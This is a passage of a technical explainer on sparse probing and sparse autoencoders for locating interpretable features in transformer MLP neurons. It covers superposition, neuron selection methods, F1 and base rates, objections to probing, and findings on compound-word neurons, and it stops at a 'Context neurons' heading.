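# Sparse probing and sparse autoencoders for finding interpretable features in the MLP neurons of language models

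## What an MLP layer computes and where its features can be measured

A large language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Almost all are transformers, which are stacks of layers that each contain an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The attention block moves information between token positions. The MLP processes each position separately, passing a vector through thousands of simple units, called neurons, and adding the result to the model's running state. According to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), the MLP layers contain about two thirds of a transformer's parameters and do most of the work of extracting properties of the text.

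Looking at neurons one by one is a poor way to find out which neurons represent which properties, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Sparse probing, the method of Gurnee and colleagues, starts from a labelled property such as "this text is French" and searches for the few neurons that predict it. Sparse autoencoders, which Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) applied to language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, learn a large set of directions from the model's activations without any labels. An MLP layer produces several vectors on the way from input to output, and the results of either method depend a good deal on which vector it is run on.

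### The arithmetic of one layer

At each token position a transformer keeps a vector $h$, the residual stream. It is a running sum: the token's initial embedding plus everything that earlier attention blocks and MLPs have written. An MLP layer reads this vector, rescales it with a normalising function $\gamma$, and then does three things:

$$x = \gamma(h), \qquad z = W_{\text{in}}x + b, \qquad a = \sigma(z), \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + W_{\text{out}}a + b_{\text{out}}$$

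The vector $x$ is the MLP input. Each row of $W_{\text{in}}$ holds the input weights of one neuron, so the neuron's pre-activation $z_i$ is a weighted sum of the coordinates of $x$, plus a bias that sets a threshold. The nonlinearity $\sigma$ then acts on each $z_i$ separately. The simplest choice, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero; the models that Gurnee and colleagues studied use GELU, a smooth variant. The result $a_i$ is the neuron's activation, and "neuron" on its own means this number. Each neuron adds its column of $W_{\text{out}}$, a fixed direction, to the residual stream, scaled by $a_i$.

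In the standard design described by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the MLP reads the residual stream after the same layer's attention block has added its output. EleutherAI's open Pythia models, on which both founding papers rely, run attention and MLP in parallel, so the MLP reads the same vector as the attention block. For a fixed input, Barez and colleagues treat the normalisation before the MLP as an affine map with a single scalar rescaling factor, and the affine part can be folded into the neighbouring weight matrices. Normalising therefore changes the vector's length from token to token much more than it changes which directions carry information.

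Most current models use a different hidden layer. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, replaced the first matrix and its nonlinearity with a product of two projections of the input. For one neuron,

$$a_i = f(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x)$$

where $g_i$ is the neuron's gate vector, $u_i$ its "up" vector and $f$ a nonlinearity. (Shazeer leaves out the biases.) With the column that it writes to the stream, a gated neuron has three vectors instead of two, which is how *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) defines it. The version called SwiGLU takes $f(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) lists Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen3 as SwiGLU models and Gemma 2 as a user of the GELU-based version; *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) adds DeepSeek-V2 and Kimi K2. Mixture-of-experts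 models, which route each token to a few of many separate MLPs, use SwiGLU inside the experts as well, according to *Confidence-Adaptive SwiGLU for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026).

Gating changes the range of values an activation can take. A GELU neuron is either active or close to zero, and its activation never falls far below zero. A gated neuron can be strongly negative. For example, if the gate projection is 3 and the up projection is −2, SwiGLU gives about 2.86 × −2, or −5.7. If the gate projection falls to −3, the activation shrinks to 0.28. So the gate mostly determines whether the neuron is active, while the up projection determines the sign and much of the size. The same neuron may well mean different things when it is strongly positive and when it is strongly negative. A product is also harder than a weighted sum to rewrite in terms of the input's features. Both founding papers studied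 ungated models, so applying their findings to current gated models is an extrapolation.

### Features, polysemanticity and superposition

A feature is a property of the text that the model represents. This definition is loose, and those in the literature are not much more precise. Gurnee and colleagues require a property that most humans would recognise. Because a model might use properties nobody understands yet, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, prefer a slightly circular definition: a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Barez and colleagues use the word for the geometric structure inside the model, and require it to have a causal effect on the model's behaviour.

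A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to exactly one feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features. Whether the features are related matters because a neuron active on knives, forks and spoons presumably responds to one subject (cutlery), whereas a neuron active on dice and poetry responds to two. Gurnee and colleagues, who give both examples, concede that the boundary is subjective.

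The leading explanation for why training produces polysemantic neurons is superposition, the representation of more features than there are dimensions. It assumes that each feature has a direction in activation space, and that the activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its strength. Barez and colleagues regard this linear assumption as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Only $n$ directions can be exactly perpendicular in a space of $n$ dimensions, but if small overlaps are tolerable, the number of available directions grows exponentially with $n$.

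Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a tiny network that had to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also produces a reading of 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for each of the other two features. The ReLU removes the negative readings, and a small negative bias can remove the positive ones.

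This works only while few features are active together. If two neighbours of the same feature were both active, they would add up to a false reading of 0.62 for that feature. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish two kinds of interference. In alternating interference, one feature is present and the model must not register another in its place. In simultaneous interference, both are present and the model must register each at the right strength, which is much harder with a GELU. If two independent features each occur with probability $p$, alternating interference occurs with a frequency of roughly $2p$ and simultaneous interference with a frequency of $p^2$. For features that occur once in a thousand tokens, that is one token in 500 against one in a million. The benefit of representing a feature is proportional to $p$, so as features become rarer, simultaneous interference soon becomes negligible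 compared with that benefit.

Features can be distributed over several neurons without being in superposition, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose two neurons represent two features, one with the direction (1, 1) and the other with the direction (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, so someone who inspected one neuron at a time would call each of them polysemantic. But the two directions are perpendicular, and a rotation by 45 degrees separates them perfectly. Elhage and colleagues give an algebraic test for superposition. If the feature directions are the columns of a matrix $W$, there is superposition exactly when $W^\top W$ has no inverse. The inverse exists for the two perpendicular columns in this example, but not if a third column is added in the same two dimensions.

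Superposition without distributed representation is also possible, though odder. Gurnee and colleagues imagine 100 neurons that each represent one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. Together the neurons represent 200 features, each on a single neuron, and later layers can distinguish the two features on a neuron because the model has already identified the kind of text it is processing. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a paper on the features of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, classes superposition as a subtype of distributed representation, which does not fit this example well. Gurnee and colleagues partly anticipate this problem, since the features are distributed after all if the "this is Python" signal counts as part of each feature's direction.

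Superposition is the claim that features outnumber neurons, so nobody can establish it by looking at a few neurons. Polysemanticity, by contrast, is a property of one neuron, and a distributed representation is a property of one feature. Gurnee and colleagues argue that superposition is plausible because GPT-3 has about 5 million neurons and probably stores information about more people than that, and since most names span several tokens, some nonlinearity has to recognise each one. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't measure how many features there are. Barez and colleagues still list superposition as a hypothesis in 2026, and they cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose even though the features did not outnumber the neurons.

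Gurnee and colleagues distinguish two kinds of superposition. In representational superposition, earlier layers have already computed the features, and the residual stream stores them in a limited number of dimensions until a later layer uses them. The interference between two features is then the dot product of their directions. In computational superposition, an MLP layer computes more new features than it has neurons. The nonlinearity acts on the sum of each neuron's inputs, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting interference is not well understood.

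There are proofs of principle that a layer can compute with features in superposition as well as store them. Elhage and colleagues found toy networks that computed absolute values of features in superposition. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) constructs a one-layer MLP that computes, to within a small error, the logical AND of every pair among $m$ features. The number of neurons it needs grows only as $m^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors. For 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs, while $m^{2/3}$ is 100, although constants and logarithmic factors make the actual number of neurons larger. The construction works even when the input features are themselves in superposition. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) defines a layer as computing in superposition if it has fewer neurons than output features,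 and this construction is an extreme case. It does not show that training finds such weights in a real language model.

### Four places to measure

A researcher can record the vector at four points in the layer, but individual coordinates are worth examining only at some of them. This depends on whether the vector space has a privileged basis, which is a coordinate system that the architecture makes meaningful. Elhage and colleagues use word embeddings to show what it means to lack one. If we apply an invertible linear map to an embedding and the inverse map to the weights that multiply it, the model behaves exactly as before, although every coordinate now holds something different. The architecture therefore doesn't make any coordinate of the embedding special.

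Rotating a layer's pre-activations and undoing the rotation after the nonlinearity can change the network's output. For example, with two neurons and a ReLU, the pre-activations (1, −1) become the activations (1, 0). If the pre-activations are first rotated by 45 degrees, they become (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, the neuron axes matter to the computation, which creates some pressure during training for features to align with them.

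| Where | Vector | What to expect of one coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| MLP input | $x$ | Nothing in particular; features can lie in any direction |
| Pre-activation | $z = W_{\text{in}}x + b$ | Belongs to one neuron, but includes the weak and negative values that the nonlinearity will suppress |
| Neuron activation | $a = \sigma(z)$ | May match a feature, and is what the neuron passes on |
| MLP output | $W_{\text{out}}a + b_{\text{out}}$ | Nothing in particular; the neurons' contributions are mixed together |

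In a gated layer the second row splits in two, since each neuron has a gate projection and an up projection.

Experiments support the distinction fairly well. For compound words such as "social security", Gurnee and colleagues trained classifiers that each used one neuron, then repeated the test after multiplying the activations by a random matrix. The best 50 single neurons predicted the compound words better than the best 50 random mixtures of neurons did. On the residual stream, by contrast, Cunningham and colleagues found that the coordinate axes were no more interpretable than random directions, judged by how well a language model's description of each direction predicted its activations on other text. The theory predicts this result, but it was not guaranteed, because the optimiser that trains these models is known to leave some information along the residual axes.

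The MLP output gives a third comparison. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of coordinates that could account for how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. They ranked the coordinates by estimated effect, kept the top ones and fixed the rest at their average values. Sets of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than sets of MLP output coordinates that did equally well, even though only a single matrix multiplication separates the two vectors. Arora and colleagues hypothesize that the privileged basis explains the gap, and it is hard to think of a better explanation. A privileged basis makes it sensible to ask whether a given neuron has one clean meaning, but doesn't guarantee that it does.

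The two founding papers measured features in different places. Gurnee and colleagues probed neuron activations immediately after the GELU in seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, which have 512 and 1,024 dimensions. Because Pythia runs attention and the MLP in parallel, the residual stream is the MLP's input before normalisation, so their main results describe that input rather than the neurons' activations. They report their MLP results in an appendix and call them a "mixed success". Many of the directions they learned there were more interpretable than neurons, but many others never became active on any text. Undoing superposition requires finding more working directions than there are neurons, and outside the early layers the method often failed to do this.

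The methods also require different data and different work from the researcher. A sparse probe is a linear classifier that uses at most $k$ neurons, and training it requires a dataset labelled with where the feature occurs. The researcher therefore knows which feature the selected neurons predict, such as French text. The same labelled data can be reused for another model if the tokenisation allows it. A sparse autoencoder needs only a large supply of activations, and it learns to reconstruct each one from a small number of active hidden units, or latents, each with its own direction. It can find features that nobody thought to label, which a probe cannot. But the latents have no names, so the researcher or, often in practice, another language model has to work out from examples what each one responds to, and the feature the researcher cared about may not be among them.

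## Setting up a sparse probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know which neurons in one layer of Pythia 1B indicate that a text is French. The researcher runs labelled French and non-French texts through the model and records the layer's activations in a table with one row per example and one column per neuron. They then use a selection method to pick a few columns, train a logistic regression to predict the label from those columns alone, and test it on new texts. Gurnee and colleagues repeated this for every layer of their seven models and for more than 100 features. Many of the mistakes in this procedure come from the choice of examples.

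### Building the dataset

The negative examples largely determine which feature the probe finds. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with the feature "is a politician". If the dataset contains only people's names, some of them politicians, a neuron that responds to anything political separates the two classes well, even though it would also respond to "the Democratic Party". If the negatives are random tokens, a neuron that responds to people in general also separates the classes well, because few random tokens concern people outside politics. A dataset needs both kinds of negative, and probably political text that names nobody, for a good score to be evidence that a neuron responds to politicians in particular.

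Gurnee and colleagues designed their datasets to keep a probe from succeeding on simpler cues. For the compound word "social security", they used 2,000 short sequences that end in the pair, 4,000 that end in "social" and some other word, and 4,000 that end in some other word and "security". A neuron that only detects "security" would give a false positive on every sequence in the last group. For verb tense, the negatives are all verbs, so a probe can't succeed by recognising verbs. For facts about people, they recorded activations only on the surname, because a first name often gives away a person's gender, and they let no name appear more than three times.

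Some confounders remain. The French texts come from the proceedings of the European Parliament, so a neuron that responds only to French parliamentary speech would look like a neuron for French. Source files often begin with a licence notice in English, so Gurnee and colleagues ignored the first 50 tokens, a rather coarse fix. Repeated texts can also inflate a probe's test score if the same text appears in the training set. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which probes autoencoder latents rather than neurons, removes duplicates, including test texts that also occur in the training set.

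"Is French" is a property of a whole passage, and nobody knows beforehand on which of its tokens the relevant neuron will be active. The usual solution is to average each neuron's activation over all the tokens and treat the passage as one example. The average includes the neuron's activity wherever it occurs, but discards how that activity varies between tokens. For example, a neuron that is active at 0.6 on every French token has the same average as one that is active at 3 on French nouns and 0 on everything else, if a fifth of the tokens are nouns. The probe can't distinguish them, so the researcher has to check the activations on individual tokens to find out which kind of neuron it has selected.

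Averaging activations over tokens is still normal practice. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) averages over all non-padding tokens for properties of a whole text and runs separate tasks for properties of single tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* compares the average with the activation on the final token. This is an easy way to check whether a result depends on the averaging, though the final token is an arbitrary place to measure a neuron that responds to nouns.

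### Choosing the neurons

If $a$ is the vector of neuron activations, a $k$-sparse probe predicts that the feature is present when

$$w \cdot a + c > 0, \qquad \|w\|_0 \le k$$

where $w$ holds the probe's weights, $c$ is a constant and $\|w\|_0$ counts the non-zero entries of $w$. With $k = 1$ the probe is a threshold on a single neuron.

The hard part is finding the best $k$ neurons. One layer of Pythia 1B has 8,192 neurons, so there are 8,192 possible sets for $k = 1$, about 9 × 10^10 for $k = 3$ and about 5 × 10^26 for $k = 8$. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. Researchers therefore mostly score each neuron separately and keep the top $k$.

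The simplest score is the mean difference, the gap between a neuron's average activation on the positive examples $P$ and on the negative examples $N$:

$$s_j = \left|\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P} a_{ij} - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{i \in N} a_{ij}\right|$$

It takes no account of how much the neuron varies within each class. Suppose one neuron averages 5 on French and 4 on other text with a standard deviation of 5, and another averages 1 and 0 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Both have a mean difference of 1, but only the second is any use for telling the classes apart. The F-statistic corrects for this by dividing the variance between the classes by the variance within them, and in this example it comes out 625 times larger for the second neuron. Mutual information is more general. It measures how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the label, so it can also pick up a neuron that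 takes middling values on French and extreme values elsewhere. (A linear probe with one neuron couldn't exploit that pattern, however.)

All of these scores have trouble with redundancy. If the two best neurons are near-copies of each other, a ranking selects both, although the second adds almost nothing. Three other methods consider neurons together:

- L1 regularisation fits one logistic regression to all the neurons, with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights that pushes many of them to zero. The neurons with the largest remaining weights are the selection.
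- Adaptive thresholding starts from a large set, fits a regression, keeps the neurons with the largest weights and fits again, until few remain. When one of two near-copies drops out, the next fit can shift its weight to the other. A single run yields a probe at every size on the way down, and Gurnee and colleagues used it to go from 256 neurons to one.
- Optimal sparse probing looks for the set with the lowest training loss and proves that no other set does better. It uses a support vector machine, another kind of linear classifier, and a technique called cutting planes. The solver fits the classifier on one set of neurons and derives from the fit a lower limit on the loss of every other set. It moves to the set where the accumulated limits are lowest, fits again and adds another limit. Once the best loss found is as low as the limits allow, the search is over.

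Gurnee and colleagues compared most of these methods, but not adaptive thresholding, on all their models and features. They took the best layer in each case and averaged the F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, on held-out data.

| Selection method | F1, k = 1 | F1, k = 3 | F1, k = 8 | Runtime (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.663 | 0.755 | 0.26 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.890 | 0.29 |
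| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.890 | 0.30 |
| L1 regularisation | 0.818 | 0.871 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.863 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.876 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

The fastest method is nearly as good as the slowest, which takes about 180 times as long. Gurnee and colleagues recommend the mean difference when speed matters, adaptive thresholding for a sweep over many values of $k$, and optimal sparse probing when the researcher needs a guarantee. They also suggest using a fast ranking to find the relevant layers and neurons, then an optimal method to refine and verify the choice.

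The table somewhat overstates how well the mean difference performs. To save computing time, Gurnee and colleagues first reduced every layer to the 1,024 neurons with the largest mean difference, so no method could select a neuron that the mean difference had ranked very low. For optimal sparse probing they kept only 50, so its guarantee covers the 19,600 possible triples from that shortlist but not the other 9 × 10^10. The solver also had a one-minute limit, which it often reached at larger $k$, and the guarantee applies to training loss at one strength of regularisation. These limits presumably explain why L1 regularisation could do better than the "optimal" method at $k = 8$.

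Newer solvers may make such a short shortlist unnecessary. They use branch and bound, which decides whether to include each variable one at a time and abandons a partial choice once the lower bound on its loss exceeds the best loss found so far. Liu, Shafiee and Lodi (2025), in *Scalable First-order Method for Certifying Optimal k-Sparse GLMs*, made those bounds much faster to compute. Liu and Lodi (2026), in *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches*, process many partial choices at once on a graphics processor and report that this is 10 to 100 times faster than processing them one by one. The tests in *GPU-friendly and Linearly Convergent First-order Methods for Certifying Optimal k-sparse GLMs* (2026) include synthetic problems with up to 16,000 variables at $k = 10$ and a logistic regression on real data with 91,598 variables, which is more than the number of neurons in any Pythia layer.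 None of those variables were neurons, though, and the correlated activations of neurons could make the problem harder.

Going by the table, a certified choice would raise F1 by about 0.01. Liu and Lodi's method can also list every near-optimal set, which might be more useful. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a sparse probe can leave out an important neuron because another neuron carries the same information in the probing dataset. The list would show which neurons are interchangeable.

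The mean difference has remained the default. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses it on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, over 113 tasks from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), which applies the same kind of probe to autoencoder latents. The only substantial change is for gated layers, where a neuron can be strongly positive or strongly negative. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* splits the activation by sign after the gate and up projections have been multiplied, so each neuron supplies two candidates. Without the split, a neuron at +4 on half of the French examples, −4 on the other half and 0 on everything else would have a mean difference of zero, whereas with it each candidate has a mean difference of 2. *Beyond SAEs* (2026), which ranks learned directions instead of neurons, divides each direction's activations by their average non-zero size before taking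 the difference, so that a direction can't rank at the top just because its activations are large.

Eight random neurons reached a surprisingly high 0.755 in the table, so a high score should be compared with a random baseline. *NeuroActiSep* (2026), which uses MLP neurons to detect factual errors in a model's answers, draws its random neurons from the same layers as the selected ones. On the question set TriviaQA, the selected neurons beat the random average for every model and every number of neurons. On TruthfulQA, they beat it only up to 64 neurons for a Mistral model and, by a smaller margin, up to 128 for a Llama model. A few hundred random neurons can recover much of the signal. Selection therefore finds a small set of useful neurons, but a good score doesn't mean the other neurons lack the information.

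### Fitting and scoring the probe

Gurnee and colleagues then fit a new logistic regression to the chosen neurons, whichever method selected them. Because every method uses the same kind of classifier, a difference in score reflects the choice of neurons. The regression gives extra weight to the rarer class, because otherwise it could do well on a feature present in 11% of examples by always predicting that the feature is absent.

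Sparse probes use neuron activations measured after the nonlinearity, for two reasons. First, the classifier is a weighted sum of neurons, and the rest of the model also receives the neurons as a weighted sum, $W_{\text{out}}a$, so later layers can use a linear combination of activations. They may not be able to use a combination of pre-activations. For example, a probe could separate two classes on which a neuron's pre-activations are −3 and −6, but GELU turns these into −0.004 and practically 0, so later layers receive almost none of the difference. Second, pre-activations are a linear function of the MLP input, so any linear probe on them is equivalent to some linear probe on that input, and only a probe on the activations can benefit from what the nonlinearity has computed.

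The test set must not include examples used to select neurons or fit the weights. If 8,192 neurons were independent random noise, the best one would still have a correlation of nearly 0.4 with the labels of 100 examples by chance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* also keeps validation examples from influencing which latents it picks. It uses cross-validation to set the strength of regularisation and repeats the selection inside each training fold. Gurnee and colleagues score on held-out data but use the same data to choose which layer to report, which biases both their result and the random baseline slightly upward.

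Three numbers describe the result. Precision is the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of true positives that it finds. F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Here $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. The formula leaves out true negatives, so a probe can't score well just by recognising that most text lacks the feature.

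There is some independent support for F1. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 measures of how well a concept describes a neuron. If someone deletes half of the concept's labels at random, or adds many wrong ones, a reliable measure should fall. Only F1 and four others passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union and the area under the precision–recall curve. Accuracy failed, and so did the mean difference. To see why, take a neuron that is active at 1 on exactly the 1% of tokens that have some feature. Deleting half the labels lowers the mean difference only from 1 to 0.995, while F1 falls from 1 to 0.67. This doesn't make the mean difference a bad way to draw up a shortlist, where the labels stay fixed and the neurons vary. It does mean that a large mean difference is weak evidence that the neuron matches the feature.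 (Oikarinen and colleagues use "precision" and "recall" the other way round, but F1 is the same either way.)

Even F1 depends heavily on how common the feature is in the dataset. Consider a neuron with 95% recall that also responds to 1% of the tokens without the feature. If a fraction $p$ of the tokens have the feature, its precision is

$$\frac{0.95\,p}{0.95\,p + 0.01\,(1-p)}$$

| Share of tokens with the feature | Precision | F1 |
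|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 0.97 |
| 11% | 92% | 0.94 |
| 1% | 49% | 0.65 |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 0.02 |

Every row describes the same neuron. In a million tokens of ordinary text, a feature that occurs once in 10,000 tokens occurs 100 times. The neuron responds to 95 of these occurrences and to 9,999 other tokens. To reach even 50% precision, it would have to respond to fewer than one in 10,000 of the tokens without the feature.

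The datasets of Gurnee and colleagues have between 11% and 50% positive examples, so their scores all come from the favorable, high-base-rate end of the table. They found the problem in one of their own neurons, which had an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers even though titles accounted for less than half of its activations on the raw text. The formula alone can't convert a score from one base rate to another, because the false-positive rate also depends on which negatives are used. A neuron that does well against hand-picked near-misses could do better or worse on ordinary text, so it has to be tested there as well.

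### Older objections to probing

Researchers had been training probes on language models for years before anyone limited them to a few neurons. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) surveys the objections to probing. Using only a few neurons addresses some of these objections better than others.

A powerful probe may learn the task itself instead of revealing what the model represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech. A probe can predict these tags only by memorising which word has which tag. On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe predicted real parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and a small neural network with 97.3%. On the random tags, the linear probe reached 71.2% and the network 92.8%. Most of the network's success could therefore have come from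 memorisation, and even the linear probe memorised a good deal.

A sparse probe has far less capacity to memorize labels. With $k = 1$, it has one weight and one threshold, and choosing one neuron out of 8,192 adds only 13 bits of freedom. Choosing three adds about 36 bits, still far fewer than a table of tags for thousands of words would need. So sparsity largely resolves the objection, as Gurnee and colleagues claim.

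*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to control tasks as a measure because they don't resemble language. In English "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag. Belinkov also reports the argument that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information a representation contains. That may be right for estimating information, but a sparse probe is meant to find where the information is concentrated, and a complex probe would be worse at that.

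Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, pointed out that a high score can come from a good ranking of neurons or from a good classifier, and that earlier work had used one method both to rank neurons and to classify. They paired each ranking with two classifiers and tested them on grammatical properties such as tense and gender in the multilingual model M-BERT. (Their "neurons" are the 768 coordinates of a word's representation, not MLP neurons.) In some cases, one classifier using a random order or a reversed ranking beat the other using its best ranking. Only about half of the 156 combinations of language, property and layer showed the expected pattern, in which every ranking beat a random order and every reversed ranking did worse than random.

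Gurnee and colleagues offer optimal sparse probing as the answer to this objection, because a proof of optimality doesn't depend on a ranking. It only partly answers the objection, since they used a mean-difference ranking to shortlist the 50 neurons. Refitting the same logistic regression after every selection method probably helps more, at least for comparisons between methods.

Sparsity does little to answer the last objection, that a model may represent a feature without using it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentence pairs, so tense could not help. A probe still recovered tense from one of these networks with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for the same kind of network trained on an equal amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing. Much of the information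 came from pretrained word embeddings, as accuracy fell to about 61% when a similar network started from random embeddings. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the simplicity of sparse probes makes them a more reliable sign of use, but later concede that probing offers limited insight into causation. The concession seems right, because a single neuron could just as easily represent a feature the model doesn't use.

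Testing whether a model uses the information in the selected coordinates requires changing the activations and seeing how the output changes. Antverg and Belinkov shifted the coordinates towards their average for the opposite value, for example from singular to plural, and counted how often the model predicted the same word in the other form. Ranking by mean difference, which had usually done worse than the other two rankings in probing, did best in most cases here. For Spanish number in the last layer, it produced the intended change in 40% of predictions with 80 coordinates, compared with 23% with 150 coordinates for the next best ranking. For English tense, it did slightly worse than one other ranking but needed fewer coordinates. The kind of intervention also mattered. Shifting the top 50 coordinates for Spanish gender in an early layer produced the intended change in 37% of predictions,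 while setting the same 50 to zero produced it in none.

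## Reading the result of a sparse probe

A sparse probe returns a few neurons, a weight for each and a set of scores. Suppose one neuron separates French from other text with an F1 of 0.95. It could be a neuron specifically for French, one of several neurons that jointly represent French while also responding to other things, or a neuron for something that merely accompanies French in the dataset. The score also doesn't show whether the model uses the neuron. Gurnee and colleagues spent most of their paper distinguishing these cases by examining the neurons their probes selected.

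The seven Pythia models range from 12,288 neurons (at 70 million parameters) to 524,288 (at 6.9 billion). EleutherAI trained them all on the same text in the same order, so they differ mainly in size. The features are all binary and fall into ten collections: a document's natural language, a source file's programming language, a document's source, parts of speech, grammatical dependencies, morphology, surface properties such as capital letters, compound words, LaTeX structure, and facts about people.

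These findings date from 2023 and cover one family of ungated models, the largest of which is small by current standards. Gurnee and colleagues expected the basic insights to transfer to models like GPT-4. They were less confident about continuous features, and they described much of their analysis as ad hoc.

### Compound words

Gurnee and colleagues probed for 21 two-token compounds, such as "social security", that mean something neither token means alone. For each compound, they found many single neurons that separated it almost perfectly from phrases containing only one of its words. In a much larger body of text, these neurons were also active on a huge variety of unrelated phrases, so they were less specialized than the probe results had suggested. One neuron in the smallest model, for example, responds both to "prime factors" and to the fragment "International Coven".

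A later layer can still recover the compound from such neurons by adding several of them together. Gurnee and colleagues show three neurons from one layer that are all active on "social security" and mostly inactive on phrases with just one of the two words. Each is also active on other text, sometimes more strongly than on "social security", but this other text overlaps little between the three. As an invented example, suppose each neuron has an activation of 3 on "social security", 5 on its own unrelated phrases, and 0 on the other neurons' phrases. No threshold on a single neuron isolates the compound, but the sum is 9 for "social security" and 5 for the unrelated phrases. In the real data, the sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination they observed.

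Phrases suit this arrangement unusually well. Only one two-token phrase can end at a given token, so two of them are never present at once to interfere with each other. They are also easy to detect, because a neuron needs only the current token and the previous one, which attention can supply. The neuron can therefore activate much more strongly on the phrase than on near misses. The difference would be smaller for a feature like "this is French", which may depend on many small pieces of evidence.

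Three polysemantic neurons can't establish superposition, so Gurnee and colleagues still rely on their argument from the large number of names and phrases. They also have to rule out that the features are merely rotated away from the neuron axes, which is why they made a comparison with a random basis.

In that comparison, which covered layers 1 to 4 of Pythia 1B, they found that single neurons predicted the compounds better than random mixtures did. Usually between one and five neurons scored well above the others, though the rest of the top 50 still had high F1 scores. As they gave the probe more neurons, its test loss fell along a power law up to some number and then stopped falling. They tentatively suggest that this number indicates how many neurons the model uses for the feature.

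The experiment probably understates how well features align with neurons. The probes only had to distinguish a compound from phrases that shared one of its words, and random mixtures can do this using incidental cues. Overall, there is good evidence for polysemantic neurons that work in combination, but the evidence that features outnumber neurons is still indirect.

### The weight-and-bias signature

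The weights supply a second line of evidence. Suppose a network has to store $n$ features in two dimensions, with exactly one feature present at a time, and recover each with a ReLU. Gurnee and colleagues place the feature directions evenly around a circle of radius $\alpha$. When feature $i$ is present, the reading for feature $j$ is

$$\text{ReLU}\left(\alpha^2\cos\frac{2\pi(i-j)}{n} + b\right)$$

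The reading should be 1 for the feature that is present and 0 for its nearest neighbours, which requires

$$\alpha^2 = \frac{1}{1-\cos(2\pi/n)}, \qquad b = -\frac{\cos(2\pi/n)}{1-\cos(2\pi/n)}$$

Here $\alpha$ is also the norm of each unit's input weights. The norm is 1.2 and the bias −0.45 with 5 features, 2.3 and −4.2 with 10, and 22.5 and −506 with 100. Adding features to the circle makes neighbouring directions more alike, so the weights have to grow to stretch the small remaining difference to 1, and the bias has to cancel nearly everything else.

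Large input weights combined with large negative biases could be a sign of superposition. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the two quantities for every neuron in all seven models and found the pattern mostly in early layers. They infer that the first quarter of the MLP layers uses substantially more superposition than the rest.

This evidence is much weaker than the evidence from compound words. The construction has one output unit per feature, so it describes representational, not computational, superposition. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this, and that something else might explain the weights. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons that recur in models trained from different random seeds. The recurring neurons had larger weights and larger negative biases than other neurons in the same layer, and they appeared to be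 unusually monosemantic. A large negative bias keeps a neuron inactive on most text, which is useful whether the neuron detects one rare feature or many. The signature is therefore compatible with superposition but isn't enough to identify it.

### Context neurons

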